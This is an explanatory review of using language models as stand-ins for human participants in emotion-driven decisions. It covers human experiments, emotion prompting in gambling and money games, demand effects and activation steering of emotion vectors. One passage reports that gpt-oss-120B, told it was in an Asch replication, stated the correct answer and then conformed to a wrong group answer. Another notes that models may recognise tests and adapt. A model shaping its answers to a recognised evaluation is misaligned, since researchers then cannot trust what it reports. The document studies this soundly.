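# Language models as stand-ins for people in emotional decisions: how simulated emotion is produced, measured and used

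## Language models as stand-ins for people, and how emotion changes human choice

A simulated participant is a large language model, or one run of such a model, that answers a psychology or economics study in place of a person. The researcher gives the model the instructions a human volunteer would read, sometimes with a description of the person it should answer as, and records its reply as the volunteer's choice. Companies already sell simulated participants for market research, according to *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), a methodological guide for psychologists, and some academics have proposed using them as substitutes for human volunteers. Some of this work concerns choices that emotion may sway, such as whether to gamble, what price to ask for a possession or whether to turn down an insulting offer. To judge the model's answers in these cases, readers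 need to know something about how the answers are produced and how people act in the same situation, which is less settled than textbooks suggest.

### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, it repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in a vast body of human writing. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce it slightly. With enough training, the program can plausibly continue almost any passage, including one that begins "I was so angry that I". Its patterns for what angry people do come from the training text, which includes fiction, forum posts and many psychology papers, rather than from rules written by programmers.

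Pretraining produces a base model. Chat assistants have also gone through post-training, in which developers train the model further to follow instructions and reply in ways that people like. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers use the predictions to train the first model to give replies that would score well. Post-training matters for the study of emotion because a base model continues a text in the voice of whoever seems to be writing it, whereas an assistant has its own manner, and raters may well have preferred a calm and helpful one. Lin advises researchers to compare the two kinds of model, because post-training can add biases.

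A model can give different answers to the same question because it draws each word from a range of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The training text also ends at a certain date, so a model cannot reflect later changes in public attitudes.

Simulated participants appeal to researchers mostly because they are fast and cheap. Lin also suggests using them to test a questionnaire before giving it to people, and to approximate groups that are hard to recruit. Emotion researchers have another reason, since their experiments can be unpleasant to take part in. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of a well-known set of four experiments on fear, anger and risk. They left out the one that deliberately produced emotions in its participants because they wanted to confirm the other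 three first. In an earlier draft, Lu and colleagues add that the fourth belongs in a controlled laboratory, "with careful attention to the possible impact on the participants". Simulated participants do not raise that concern, or at least not in the same form.

### Four ways of matching people

An experiment with highlighter pens shows the kind of emotional effect on choice that a language model would have to match to stand in for people. Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004), in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, recruited 199 people, most of them Carnegie Mellon students, and had each watch a film clip of about four minutes in a private cubicle. The sadness group saw the death of a boy's mentor in *The Champ*, the disgust group saw a man use a filthy toilet in *Trainspotting*, and a neutral group saw fish at the Great Barrier Reef. The sadness and disgust groups then wrote about how they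 would feel in the situation shown.

The participants then took part in what looked like an unrelated study. Half already had a set of highlighters, and on each of 28 lines they chose between keeping it and trading it for cash, in amounts from $0.50 to $14.00. The other half had no set and chose between getting one and getting the same amounts of cash. The experimenters then picked one line at random and carried out the choice made on it, which gave everybody a reason to answer truthfully.

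People usually want more money for something they own than they would forgo to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. The effect appeared in the neutral group, where owners wanted $4.80 for the set on average and non-owners valued it at $3.70. Disgust lowered both prices and closed the gap. Sadness lowered the owners' price and raised the non-owners' price, which reversed the gap. Lerner and colleagues had predicted this, theorizing that disgust makes people want to expel things and take nothing in, while sadness makes them want to change their circumstances, which they can do by selling or acquiring.

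They also took two precautions that experimenters now have to rethink for models. They asked participants to rate 27 feelings, only five of which were relevant to the study, to confirm that the clips had produced the intended emotion (a manipulation check). They also asked participants how they thought the two studies were linked. Nobody guessed, which makes a demand effect unlikely, where participants change their answers because they have worked out what the experimenter wants. The main weakness is the small sample of 199 people across six groups, about 33 in each. The rise in the non-owners' price only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). A second study repeated the finding for selling prices.

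Suppose a researcher runs the highlighter experiment on 199 simulated participants. Their fidelity, meaning how closely they match people, can be judged in four separate respects. The first is the average answer, such as whether neutral owners ask for about $4.80. The second is the direction of the effect. Sad owners should ask for less than neutral owners, and a model could get that right even if all its prices were absurd. The third is the size of the effect, which is harder to match because the price would have to fall by about as much as it does in people. The fourth is the spread between individuals. The human valuations ran from $0.50 to $14.00, with a mean of $3.64 and a standard deviation of $2.20. If all 199 simulated participants answered $3.64, the overall average would be perfect but the differences between individuals would be missing.

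A researcher deciding whether a hypothesis deserves a proper experiment may only need a model to get the direction of an effect right. One working out how many volunteers to recruit needs both the size of the effect and the spread of responses, because the number depends on the ratio between them. Lin's survey of the evidence suggests that models often miss the diversity of real human responses, and that their preferences on moral questions are more extreme and less nuanced than people's. Raising the model's sampling temperature probably won't fix this, because it adds random variation to each answer, whereas a stingy person and a generous one differ consistently across questions.

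### Kinds of emotion

The sadness in the highlighter experiment was incidental emotion: its cause, a film, had nothing to do with the price of pens. Integral emotion comes from the decision itself or its outcomes, like a responder's anger at a mean offer or a patient's fear of the operation under discussion. Experimenters like incidental emotion because they can assign it at random, and because any effect it has is hard to explain as a sensible response to the facts. Integral emotion is harder to handle, since whatever makes an offer more insulting usually makes it worse in money terms as well. (Induced emotion is a broader term, for any emotional state that an experimenter deliberately produces before a task.)

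Psychologists place emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), for example, people and models rated both from −100 to +100 after seeing how one player had shared out money. A researcher with only these two ratings could not tell a frightened participant from a furious one, because fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly activated, so they score nearly the same on both scales.

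Fear, anger, sadness and disgust can be treated as discrete emotions, each with its own effects. The leading theory of those effects, the appraisal-tendency framework, starts from how an emotion makes a person assess a situation. Fear goes with uncertainty and a lack of control, while anger and happiness both go with certainty and a sense of control. These appraisals outlast the event that caused the emotion and affect the next decision, even if it is unrelated. The framework therefore predicts that anger will affect judgements of risk much as happiness does, although anger is unpleasant and happiness is pleasant.

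### Gambles and games

Testing such predictions takes a measure of risk. The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A 10% chance of $100 has an expected value of 0.10 × $100 = $10, so a person who cares only about the average prefers it to a guaranteed $5. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, use this choice to illustrate their experiments on language models and write the comparison as

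ΔEV = pG − S,

where p is the probability of winning the amount G, and S is the sure amount. Here ΔEV is $5 in favour of gambling. Someone who takes the guaranteed $5 all the same is risk-averse, and someone who gambles when ΔEV is negative is risk-seeking.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, and λ (lambda) is the ratio of the two weights. Suppose a person is offered a coin flip that wins G or loses L, with stakes small enough that the value of money is proportional to the amount. The possible gain adds ½G to the flip's appeal and the possible loss subtracts ½λL, so the person accepts only if G > λL. With λ = 2, a person accepts a possible loss of £10 only if the possible gain is more than £20. They would decline a flip that wins £15 or loses £10, although its expected value is ½ × £15 − ½ × £10 = £2.50, while a person with λ = 1 would accept it.

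Economists study fairness with two short games. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. In the Ultimatum Game, one player, the proposer, offers a split and the other, the responder, can refuse it, in which case neither gets anything. If the proposer has £10 and offers £2, a responder who cares only about money accepts, because £2 is better than nothing. Real responders often refuse, giving up £2 to deny the proposer £8. The Dictator Game is a useful comparison because the second player cannot refuse, so fear of refusal cannot explain a generous split.

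Harlé and Sanfey (2007) found that sad responders rejected more unfair offers, while happiness had no systematic effect, according to the short account in *The interpersonal effects of emotion on rejection of severely unfair ultimatum proposal*. Emotions can also influence decisions made after they have passed. In *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, which used a sequence of Ultimatum and Dictator Games, people based later decisions on one they had made under a fleeting emotion.

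Depressed people may accept more unfair offers, even though sad people reject more. In *The impact of depression on social economic decision making*, Harlé, Allen and Sanfey found that 15 depressed participants reported a more negative reaction to unfair offers than 23 controls did, yet accepted significantly more of them. Thirty-eight people is a small sample from which to draw any conclusion, but the result should worry anyone who plans to simulate depression by telling a model that it is sad.

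### Fear, anger and a shaky yardstick

*Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001) is the standard reference on emotion and risk, and Lu and colleagues partly repeated its four experiments. Fearful people estimated risks pessimistically and chose cautiously, while angry people estimated them optimistically and took chances. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, as the appraisal account predicts. The pattern held both for emotions people brought with them and for emotions the experimenters induced.

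Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans after the September 11th attacks and found that fear raised their estimates of risk while anger lowered them. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2010), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, used substantial real-money payoffs and found that fearful people were more risk-averse than angry people when the risk came from a lottery, but less risk-averse when it came from another person's behaviour. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the kind of task.

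Later, larger studies have given the theory less support. Lu and colleagues surveyed 780 Americans online, measuring how fearful or angry they were by disposition. As the theory predicts, angrier people were more optimistic overall about their futures once the analysis controlled for their other emotions, and more fearful people were more pessimistic. But Lu and colleagues conclude that the theory did not hold for risk preference, meaning the choice between a safe and a risky option. This may be because, in the earlier draft's figures, dispositional anger was associated with risk-seeking but dispositional fear had no reliable link with caution. The simple correlation between anger and risk-seeking was also only 0.10, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation between people.

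*Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (Marini, 2023), a meta-analysis of 114 effect sizes from 26 articles, is the most useful summary of research on induced emotion. Fear made people slightly more risk-averse, while anger, sadness and happiness had no effect on average. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, gives the theory more support. Emotions of the same valence did have different effects, though these only partly matched the framework's predictions. Both analyses concern risk and uncertainty, so the evidence on highlighter prices and unfair offers still comes from the original experiments and any direct replications.

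*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports an experiment with 7,000 online participants, real payoffs and an analysis plan fixed in advance. The film clips produced large changes in the emotions they targeted but had no detectable effect on risk-taking. The experiment did not test anger alone, because the only condition with anger also included sadness and disgust. Fear had a separate condition, paired with anxiety, and was the only emotion that still showed an effect in Marini's pooled analysis.

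Averages may hide differences in anger's effect across types of risk. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) suggests that anger's effect on risk perception might be especially strong when the risk lies in righting a wrong or deterring another. A choice between a lottery and a sure sum involves neither. The evidence on loss aversion is also mixed. Tak and colleagues cite an experiment in which incidental fear increased loss aversion (λ), but in *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, the two emotions changed choices between a sure gain and a gamble and did not seem to affect loss aversion.

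"Human-like" is therefore an ambiguous description. A model that takes more risks when told it is angry matches the 2001 participants but not Marini's average. Researchers do not always distinguish the two findings. Tak and colleagues list Marini among the meta-analyses showing that anger tends to increase risk-taking, which is more than Marini's abstract supports. A model could also reproduce the 2001 result because its training text describes it. *Fear, anger, and risk* had 4,983 citations on Google Scholar by March 2022, according to Lu and colleagues, and the training text may include much of that literature.

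## Producing an emotion with words

Experimenters make a human volunteer sad by showing a film clip or asking for a sad memory. With a language model, they usually use emotion prompting, which puts text about an emotion before the task. The text may be one sentence or a short story. The choice matters because some of these texts reveal what the experiment is about.

### Four kinds of emotion prompt

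The simplest prompt just names the emotion. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT*, Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play games for money and added one sentence to the instructions: "Also, now you are angry, which can affect your choices." They used similar sentences for disgust, fear, happiness and sadness.

A prompt can also give a cause for the emotion it names. In some prompts from the same study, the model was angry because its co-player had just plagiarized its ideas, and in others because a colleague outside the game had done so. For disgust, either the co-player was dirty and smelled bad, or the model had just touched something slimy. Causes outside the game produce incidental emotion, which has nothing to do with the money being divided. The results are harder to interpret when the co-player is the cause, because someone who gives less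 to a plagiarist may be acting out of anger or may just think that plagiarists deserve less. In one run, GPT-3.5 explained a move as punishment "for plagiarizing my ideas", which fits both explanations. A prompt that mentioned the plagiarism but not the anger would help to separate them.

In the third method, the model writes the emotional text itself. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, asked GPT-3.5 for about 100 words on something that made it feel sad and anxious. They then put both the request and the reply in front of the task. This resembles the writing exercise in the highlighter experiment. The emotion's name still appears in the request, but nothing tells the model that the feeling should affect what comes next. (Later researchers have used accounts of traumatic events instead of self-written texts.)

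The fourth method is an imagined scene that never names the emotion. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, asked models to describe a scene that would make them angry, without using the word. One reply described a friend who, after months of hard work, lost a job to someone who had contributed nothing, while the whole team watched in silence. The reply avoids "angry" but ends with "frustration", which is close in meaning. Ho and colleagues inserted the scene into a conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling, and then began the task.

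### Anxiety, slot machines and stereotypes

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran one of the earliest studies of this kind. Before inducing any emotion, they checked whether GPT-3.5 could answer an anxiety questionnaire consistently. The questionnaire has 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", and four possible answers from "almost never" to "almost always". A model might tend to pick whichever answer comes first, so they presented each statement with the answers in every possible order. It might also have memorized the questionnaire, so they repeated the test with reworded statements.

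GPT-3.5 did reasonably well. Its average answers to the 21 statements correlated at 0.81 between two halves of the orderings. Its answers to the original and reworded statements correlated less strongly, at 0.52, although the overall averages were almost identical. A later version of the paper ran the checks on 16 models, and only six passed: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude-1, Google's PaLM 2 and Falcon-40b-instruct, the only open-source model of the six. Claude-2 failed because its answers to the original and reworded statements correlated at only 0.11. A study that gives a model a questionnaire without such checks may be measuring little more than the effect of the order of the options.

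The induction used three anxious texts, three happy ones and three neutral ones. In each neutral text, the model described a fact; one was a short history of the chocolate chip cookie. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-3.5's average anxiety score was 2.53 after the anxious texts, 2.03 after the neutral ones and 1.77 after the happy ones. With no text, its average was 2.20, compared with 1.98 for 300 people recruited online.

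These effects go in the expected direction, but their size depends on the baseline. The anxious texts raised the score by 0.50 compared with neutral text but by only 0.33 compared with no text, because neutral text about subjects such as cookies had lowered it. The evidence is also weaker than the statistical tests suggest, because the tests count about 12,000 answers that all came from one model and just three texts per condition. The statements were also supposed to measure trait anxiety, which is stable. A hundred words should not change it much, so GPT-3.5's answers probably reflected the preceding text more than any lasting disposition.

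To find out whether anxiety affected choices as well as ratings, Coda-Forno and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play a game with two imaginary slot machines. Each machine had its own average payout, which the model could learn only by playing, and each game lasted ten turns. A player in this position has to balance exploitation (using the machine that looks better) against exploration (learning more about the other one). They modelled the probability of choosing machine 1 as

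P = Φ(w₁V + w₂V/TU + w₃RU).

V is the estimated difference between the two machines' average payouts, TU is the total uncertainty about both machines, and RU is how much more uncertain machine 1 is than machine 2. Φ turns the sum into a probability. A large weight w₁ means the player exploits the machine that looks better. A large w₂ means random exploration, in which choices become more haphazard as total uncertainty grows. A large w₃ means directed exploration, in which the player deliberately tries the less familiar machine.

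After the happy texts, GPT-3.5 exploited more, explored less in both ways and won more than after the anxious texts. The analysis of exploration compared anxious texts with happy ones, so happiness might have reduced exploration while anxiety did nothing. Winnings did not differ significantly between the anxious and neutral texts, which is consistent with that reading. The paper's title therefore goes too far in presenting the result as anxiety increasing exploration. There is also no simple human result to match because, as the paper explains, anxious people tend to avoid uncertain options, which reduces exploration, but also place more value on information, which increases it.

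The last test concerned social bias. One question describes a grandson struggling with a taxi app and not listening to his grandfather's advice, then asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. Answering "the grandfather" follows a stereotype about age instead of the story. GPT-3.5 gave more biased answers after anxious texts than after happy ones. In the later version, biased answers became more likely as the questionnaire score rose in four of the six models that had passed the checks. The exceptions were GPT-4, which was known to have seen the test in training, and Claude-1, which Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected had seen it too.

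Models were generally least biased with no added text, so even a neutral passage could increase bias. The neutral condition is essential because comparing only anxious text with no text would mix the effect of anxiety with the effect of adding any text. The link between anxiety scores and bias held even among the neutral texts, which suggests that emotional tone matters too. But the anxious request also asked for sadness, and the happy one for relaxation, so the study does not isolate the effect of anxiety.

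### Five emotions in money games

Mozikov and colleagues tested whether emotion changes a model's choices in the same way it changes people's. They used the Dictator and Ultimatum Games and two games that players repeat over several rounds. *EAI* (Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), their larger follow-up, extended the method to 11 models, all now several generations old. Both studies used the bare label and the two kinds of cause, and set the temperature to 0, which should keep answers nearly constant.

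Neither study recruited human participants. The human figures come from published experiments, in which people gave away an average of 28% of the money in the Dictator Game and offered an average of 41% in the Ultimatum Game. The 41% is an American average, and results elsewhere range from 26% to 51%, according to the first study. Acceptance rates in *EAI* have no human figure for comparison because they depend on which offers the researchers tested. The table gives the results for English prompts.

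| | Share given, Dictator Game | Share offered, Ultimatum Game | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28% | 41% | no figure |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 35% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 48% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 48% | 45% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 49% | 64% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 52% | 52% | 42% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 41% | 42% | 23% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 27% | 50% |
| OpenChat 7B | 50% | 50% | 82% |
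| Command R+ | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| GigaChat | 49% | 44% | 52% |

Most of the models were more generous than people, splitting the money about evenly when they had no need to. GPT-4o gave much less. Mixtral came closest to people in the Dictator Game and LLaMA-2 70B in the Ultimatum Game, but neither was close in both. GPT-3.5 was fairly close in each, and Mozikov and colleagues call it the most human-like model overall.

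In the first study, the induced emotions had little effect on GPT-4, with anger the main exception. As dictator, it gave exactly half unless the prompt induced anger or sadness by only naming the emotion or by blaming the co-player, in which case it offered less. Asking it to reason step by step removed the effect of anger. As responder, it was less likely to accept offers when angry and more likely when happy, and the other emotions barely mattered. Its proposals in the Ultimatum Game fit the pattern less well, because every emotion except happiness lowered them.

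GPT-3.5 reacted far more. *EAI* repeated its experiments on this model five times, and the averages show the size of each effect:

| Induced emotion | Share given, Dictator Game | Share offered, Ultimatum Game | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 32.8% | 32.1% |
| Anger | 22.1% | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| Disgust | 27.2% | 28.0% | 5.4% |
| Fear | 32.3% | 37.0% | 24.2% |
| Happiness | 39.6% | 37.4% | 62.2% |
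| Sadness | 33.9% | 37.3% | 14.9% |

In the first study, GPT-3.5 prompted to be angry rejected almost every offer, including ones that would have given it nearly all the money. Step-by-step reasoning only partly corrected this. Angry people also reject more offers, but the effect in GPT-3.5 was clearly too large to resemble human behaviour. Mozikov and colleagues acknowledge the problem but still call GPT-3.5 a good candidate for simulating emotion in such games.

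That verdict looks generous even if only direction matters. *EAI* lists which way people's behavior shifts for 14 combinations of emotion and role. For instance, it lists anger, fear and sadness as raising people's offers in both games, and happiness as lowering them. The averages above match seven of the 14, about as many as chance would produce. In the Dictator Game, only disgust shifts the average in the direction listed for people.

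The study's main results look better because they appear to come from the first of the five runs. In that run, GPT-3.5 gave away 33.3% with no emotion and 33.6% when sad, a difference of 0.3 percentage points that *EAI* counts as a human-like increase. Over all five runs, sadness lowered the share. Even at temperature 0, the acceptance rate with no emotion also varied, from 47% in the first run to between 26% and 30% in the other four.

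The comparison with people may be unfair to the method, because the averages seem to combine all three kinds of prompt, while the human experiments mostly used outside causes. When Mozikov and colleagues separated the prompts in their first study, anger at an outsider made GPT-3.5 give more in the Dictator Game, as it does in people, and anger at the co-player made it give less. The directions of the human effects are also uncertain, since several rest on one or two experiments. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) has since reviewed the human evidence on six emotions more systematically. It includes any study whose payoffs match one of its games, even if the study used a different name for the game. This brings in more evidence but mixes experiments that may have felt quite different to the people in them.

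### Cooperation, ethics and language

In the repeated games, each model played against scripted opponents, such as one that always cooperates or one that copies the model's last move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each earn $3 if both cooperate and $2 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector earns $4 and the cooperator earns $1. Anger made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 defect more, especially when the opponent had caused it. Experiments on people have found the same.

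The results for happiness are inconsistent. The summary of *EAI* reports occasional drops in cooperation even under positive emotion, but its results section reports that happiness consistently raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cites two human experiments as support. According to the first study, one of those experiments found that people in a good mood cooperated less. The clearest drop comes from the first study's other repeated game, the Battle of the Sexes. The two players prefer different options and earn nothing unless they choose the same one, which pays $10 to the player who prefers it and $7 to the other. People usually end up taking turns. Happiness made both models more selfish, while other emotions made them more willing to accept their opponent's preferred option. GPT-4, which otherwise kept choosing its own preferred option, began to take turns by the third round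 when the prompt made it afraid or angry.

*EAI* also tested a game in which several players decide how much to pay into a common pot, which is then doubled and shared equally. The commercial models tended to keep most of their money and let others pay, particularly when prompted with anger or disgust. OpenChat cooperated the most.

For its ethics tests, *EAI* asked models to label short scenarios as "wrong" or "not wrong". Under negative emotions, the two LLaMA-2 models tended to call everything wrong, so they did badly on harmless scenarios and much better than usual on harmful ones. Most of this would not show in an overall accuracy score. GPT-4 was the least affected model and improved slightly, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus got worse with every emotion. Because happiness also made them worse, part of the decline may come from adding an irrelevant sentence.

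Another test posed moral dilemmas with no clear answer and recorded how often a model declined to choose. Emotion generally made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decline less often, but made GPT-4o decline more often. LLaMA-2 70B and both Claude models were worse at identifying stereotypes in sentences under emotions such as anger and disgust, whereas happiness improved GPT-4o's performance. The effect of an emotion therefore depends on the model and the test, and an "angry" model is not reliably harsher or more prejudiced.

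The language of the prompt could matter more than the emotion. In the Dictator Game, GPT-4o gave away 13% in English, 22% in Chinese and Arabic, 42% in Russian and 48% in German. Command R+, built to work in many languages, gave 4% in Chinese and about half in the other four. When the prompt switched from English to Russian, GPT-3.5 moved away from the human average of 28% (from 33% to 47%), while GigaChat, trained mainly on Russian, moved towards it (from 49% to 36%). In *Large language models were evaluated for emotional alignment*, a summary for general readers, Khamadeev and Mozikov conclude that models match people less well in their secondary languages. That may be true, but *EAI* compared every language with the same human averages. People's offers differ between countries, so a Russian answer far from 28% might still be close to what Russians offer.

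### The prompt gives the hypothesis away

The main weakness of these experiments is the wording of the prompt. Nobody in the highlighter experiment guessed its purpose, but Mozikov and colleagues' prompts nearly state the hypothesis by naming the emotion and adding that it can affect the model's choices. A model that has learned from its training text how angry people are supposed to behave can then behave that way. Its answer would be a demand effect, reflecting what the model has learned about anger without showing that anything like anger influenced the decision.

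In one round of the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 noted that anger "might incline towards competitive or spiteful choices", then aimed for a rational decision. When the researchers asked how it felt after that round, it answered "neutral", but it began the next round by discussing its current state of anger. A model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe what produced its answer, but these transcripts strongly suggest that GPT-4 was applying a theory of anger to the game.

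The results in *EAI* also fit the idea that models act on common beliefs about emotion. Anger makes people reject more offers in the Ultimatum Game, as most people would guess, and with English prompts all 11 models did the same. *EAI* also uses a less intuitive human finding, that disgust makes people accept more offers, but all 11 models accepted fewer. The models therefore matched people only where the human result is easy to guess. However, the human evidence on disgust is weak. The finding comes from an experiment in which something outside the game caused the disgust, and another experiment found that such disgust had little effect. A better test would use several well-replicated human effects that most people guess wrongly.

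Demand effects seem to be a smaller problem in people than psychologists once feared. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence in economics, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, researchers gave 2,254 people explicit hints about what they expected, in tasks that included a Dictator Game, and the hints made no detectable difference. These findings don't justify the same confidence about models, because developers train them to follow instructions and please their raters.

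*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on models, although it tested conformity instead of emotion. In Solomon Asch's original experiment, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and about a third went along with the group. Bose gave models a text version with scripted companions. When the prompt described a routine group task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed. When told that this was a replication of the Asch experiment, it conformed 83% of the time, and in some replies it stated the correct answer before going along with the group.

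Not every model behaves this way. In Bose's other results, naming the experiment made no difference to two Llama models. It also didn't affect whether gpt-oss-120B showed anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. The dramatic result has more than one possible explanation. The model may have recognized a famous study and reproduced its outcome, or it may have read the word "conformity" as an instruction. The second possibility is just as much of a problem for emotion prompts, because a model can easily read "you are angry" as "act angry".

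*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) points out that researchers usually keep people unaware of a study's purpose, whereas a model may recognize the test and adapt its answers. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviewed more than 40 studies that simulate groups of people and found that most of the field ignores basic safeguards of this kind. It also re-ran five influential experiments with the safeguards in place and concluded that ignoring them had led to biased or invalid results.

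*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) makes a serious case for doing the opposite and telling the model exactly what the experiment varies and which values it might have received. A model fills in whatever a vague prompt leaves out. If it is told only that it is angry, it may assume that the co-player is to blame or that the stakes are high, which it would have no reason to assume in the neutral condition. The two conditions would then differ in more than anger. In an experiment on people, random assignment prevents this because the angry and neutral groups have the same lives and the same co-players on average.

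Which side is right depends on the researcher's aim. To forecast the result of a human experiment, the researcher can give the model the whole design, as they would a human forecaster, and what the model has learned about angry people is useful if it is correct. But if the model stands in for a participant, and the researcher wants to learn whether anger changes its choices, the explicit prompt invalidates the test. Most emotion-prompting studies claim something closer to simulating a participant, but their methods are better suited to forecasting.

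Imagined scenes partly solve this problem because they leave out the name of the emotion and, more importantly, any suggestion that it should influence the task. The emotion is still easy to recognize, though this is also true of a sad film. Three human readers identified it correctly in 95% of a sample of Ho and colleagues' scenes. On average, emotion had no significant effect in Ho and colleagues' gambling task. This would be expected if the explicit wording had caused much of the effect in earlier studies, but the task and the models were different too. Running all four kinds of prompt on the same models and games, with a neutral text of equal length for each, would test this explanation.

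A more thorough remedy is to leave out the emotional text and use a task that would provoke emotion in a person. Liu and colleagues did this with unfair divisions of money, and asked for numerical ratings partly to avoid putting emotional words in the prompt. The drawback, as usual with integral emotion, is that a model that objects may be responding to the unfairness itself and not to anything like anger. Researchers who want a neutral task and a prompt free of emotional words can use activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity directly. Tak and colleagues have compared it with prompting on the same tasks.

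## Changing emotion inside the model

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without changing the prompt. The researcher measures how the model's internal numbers differ between angry text and other text, then adds that difference while the model is running. The prompt contains no hint that the model is angry or that anger might affect its choices. Because the method requires access to the model's internals, most researchers can use it only on models that anyone can download. Anthropic did the most detailed steering study of emotion, using its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

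### From stories to a direction

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack adjusts the list in turn, partly by using information from earlier tokens, a process called attention. The numbers a layer produces are the model's activity at that layer. Google's Gemma 2 27B, for example, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers per token. A concept such as anger usually corresponds to a pattern across many of these numbers, and researchers call this pattern a vector or a direction.

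Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, computed an emotion vector in three steps. They first had Claude write stories about a character who feels the emotion, ran the model on those stories and averaged its activity. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not be apparent yet. They then subtracted the average across all emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common. Lastly, they ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in its activity there, and removed those directions from the vector. In symbols,

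d = m(anger) − m(all emotions)

v = d − Σ (d · pₖ)pₖ,

where m is average activity and each pₖ is a neutral direction of length 1. The dot product d · pₖ, found by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, measures how far d points along pₖ.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token and the study covers three emotions. Average activity is (5, 4) on angry stories, (1, 1) on sad ones and (0, 4) on happy ones. The average of the three is (2, 3), and subtracting it from the angry average gives d = (3, 1) for anger. Suppose also that neutral text varies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of d with this direction is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the part to remove is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). That leaves (1.44, −1.08), or (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length 1.

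Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activity h:

h′ = h + αv.

If h is (3, 4), its dot product with the anger vector is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so it contains no anger by this measure. With α = 2.5, the new activity is (3, 4) + 2.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (5, 2.5), and the dot product rises to 2.5. The dot product with the neutral direction stays at 5. Later layers use the altered activity as their input. A negative α pushes activity away from anger. Sofroniew and colleagues express the strength of steering as a fraction of the typical length of the activity at that layer. In the example that length is 5, so the strength is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5.

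### Checking what the vectors respond to

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words and 100 story topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. Claude wrote 12 stories for each combination, or 205,200 in total. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. Ho and colleagues set a similar rule for their imagined scenes.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors responded to emotion in other text. Each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. They also wrote 12 messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning. The matching vectors generally responded to these too. The "loving" vector was active for all 12, perhaps because Claude was about to give a sympathetic reply.

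A stricter check changed only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain. Raising it to a dangerous level increased the activity of the "afraid" vector and reduced that of the "calm" vector. In another version, the user felt great and asked for more. The "terrified" vector was more active at 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, but only in later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context. The user was cheerful in both cases, so the user's mood does not explain the difference.

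The 12-message check has not transferred easily to another model. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the vector computation on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The most active vector was the wrong one for all 12 messages. After a correction for the vectors' different baselines, the right vector ranked in the top 15 for every message, but Hollowell introduced the correction after seeing the failure and does not count the result as a finding. Hollowell also took the measurement at the end of the user's message, where the signal was weaker in Claude too.

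The arrangement of the vectors replicates better. The main dimension along which Claude's vectors differ correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the second at 0.66 with arousal. Hollowell found correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, but does not treat the arousal result as replicated because it appeared only with all 171 emotions and in later layers. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found valence correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models, but the arousal results depended heavily on which model had written the stories.

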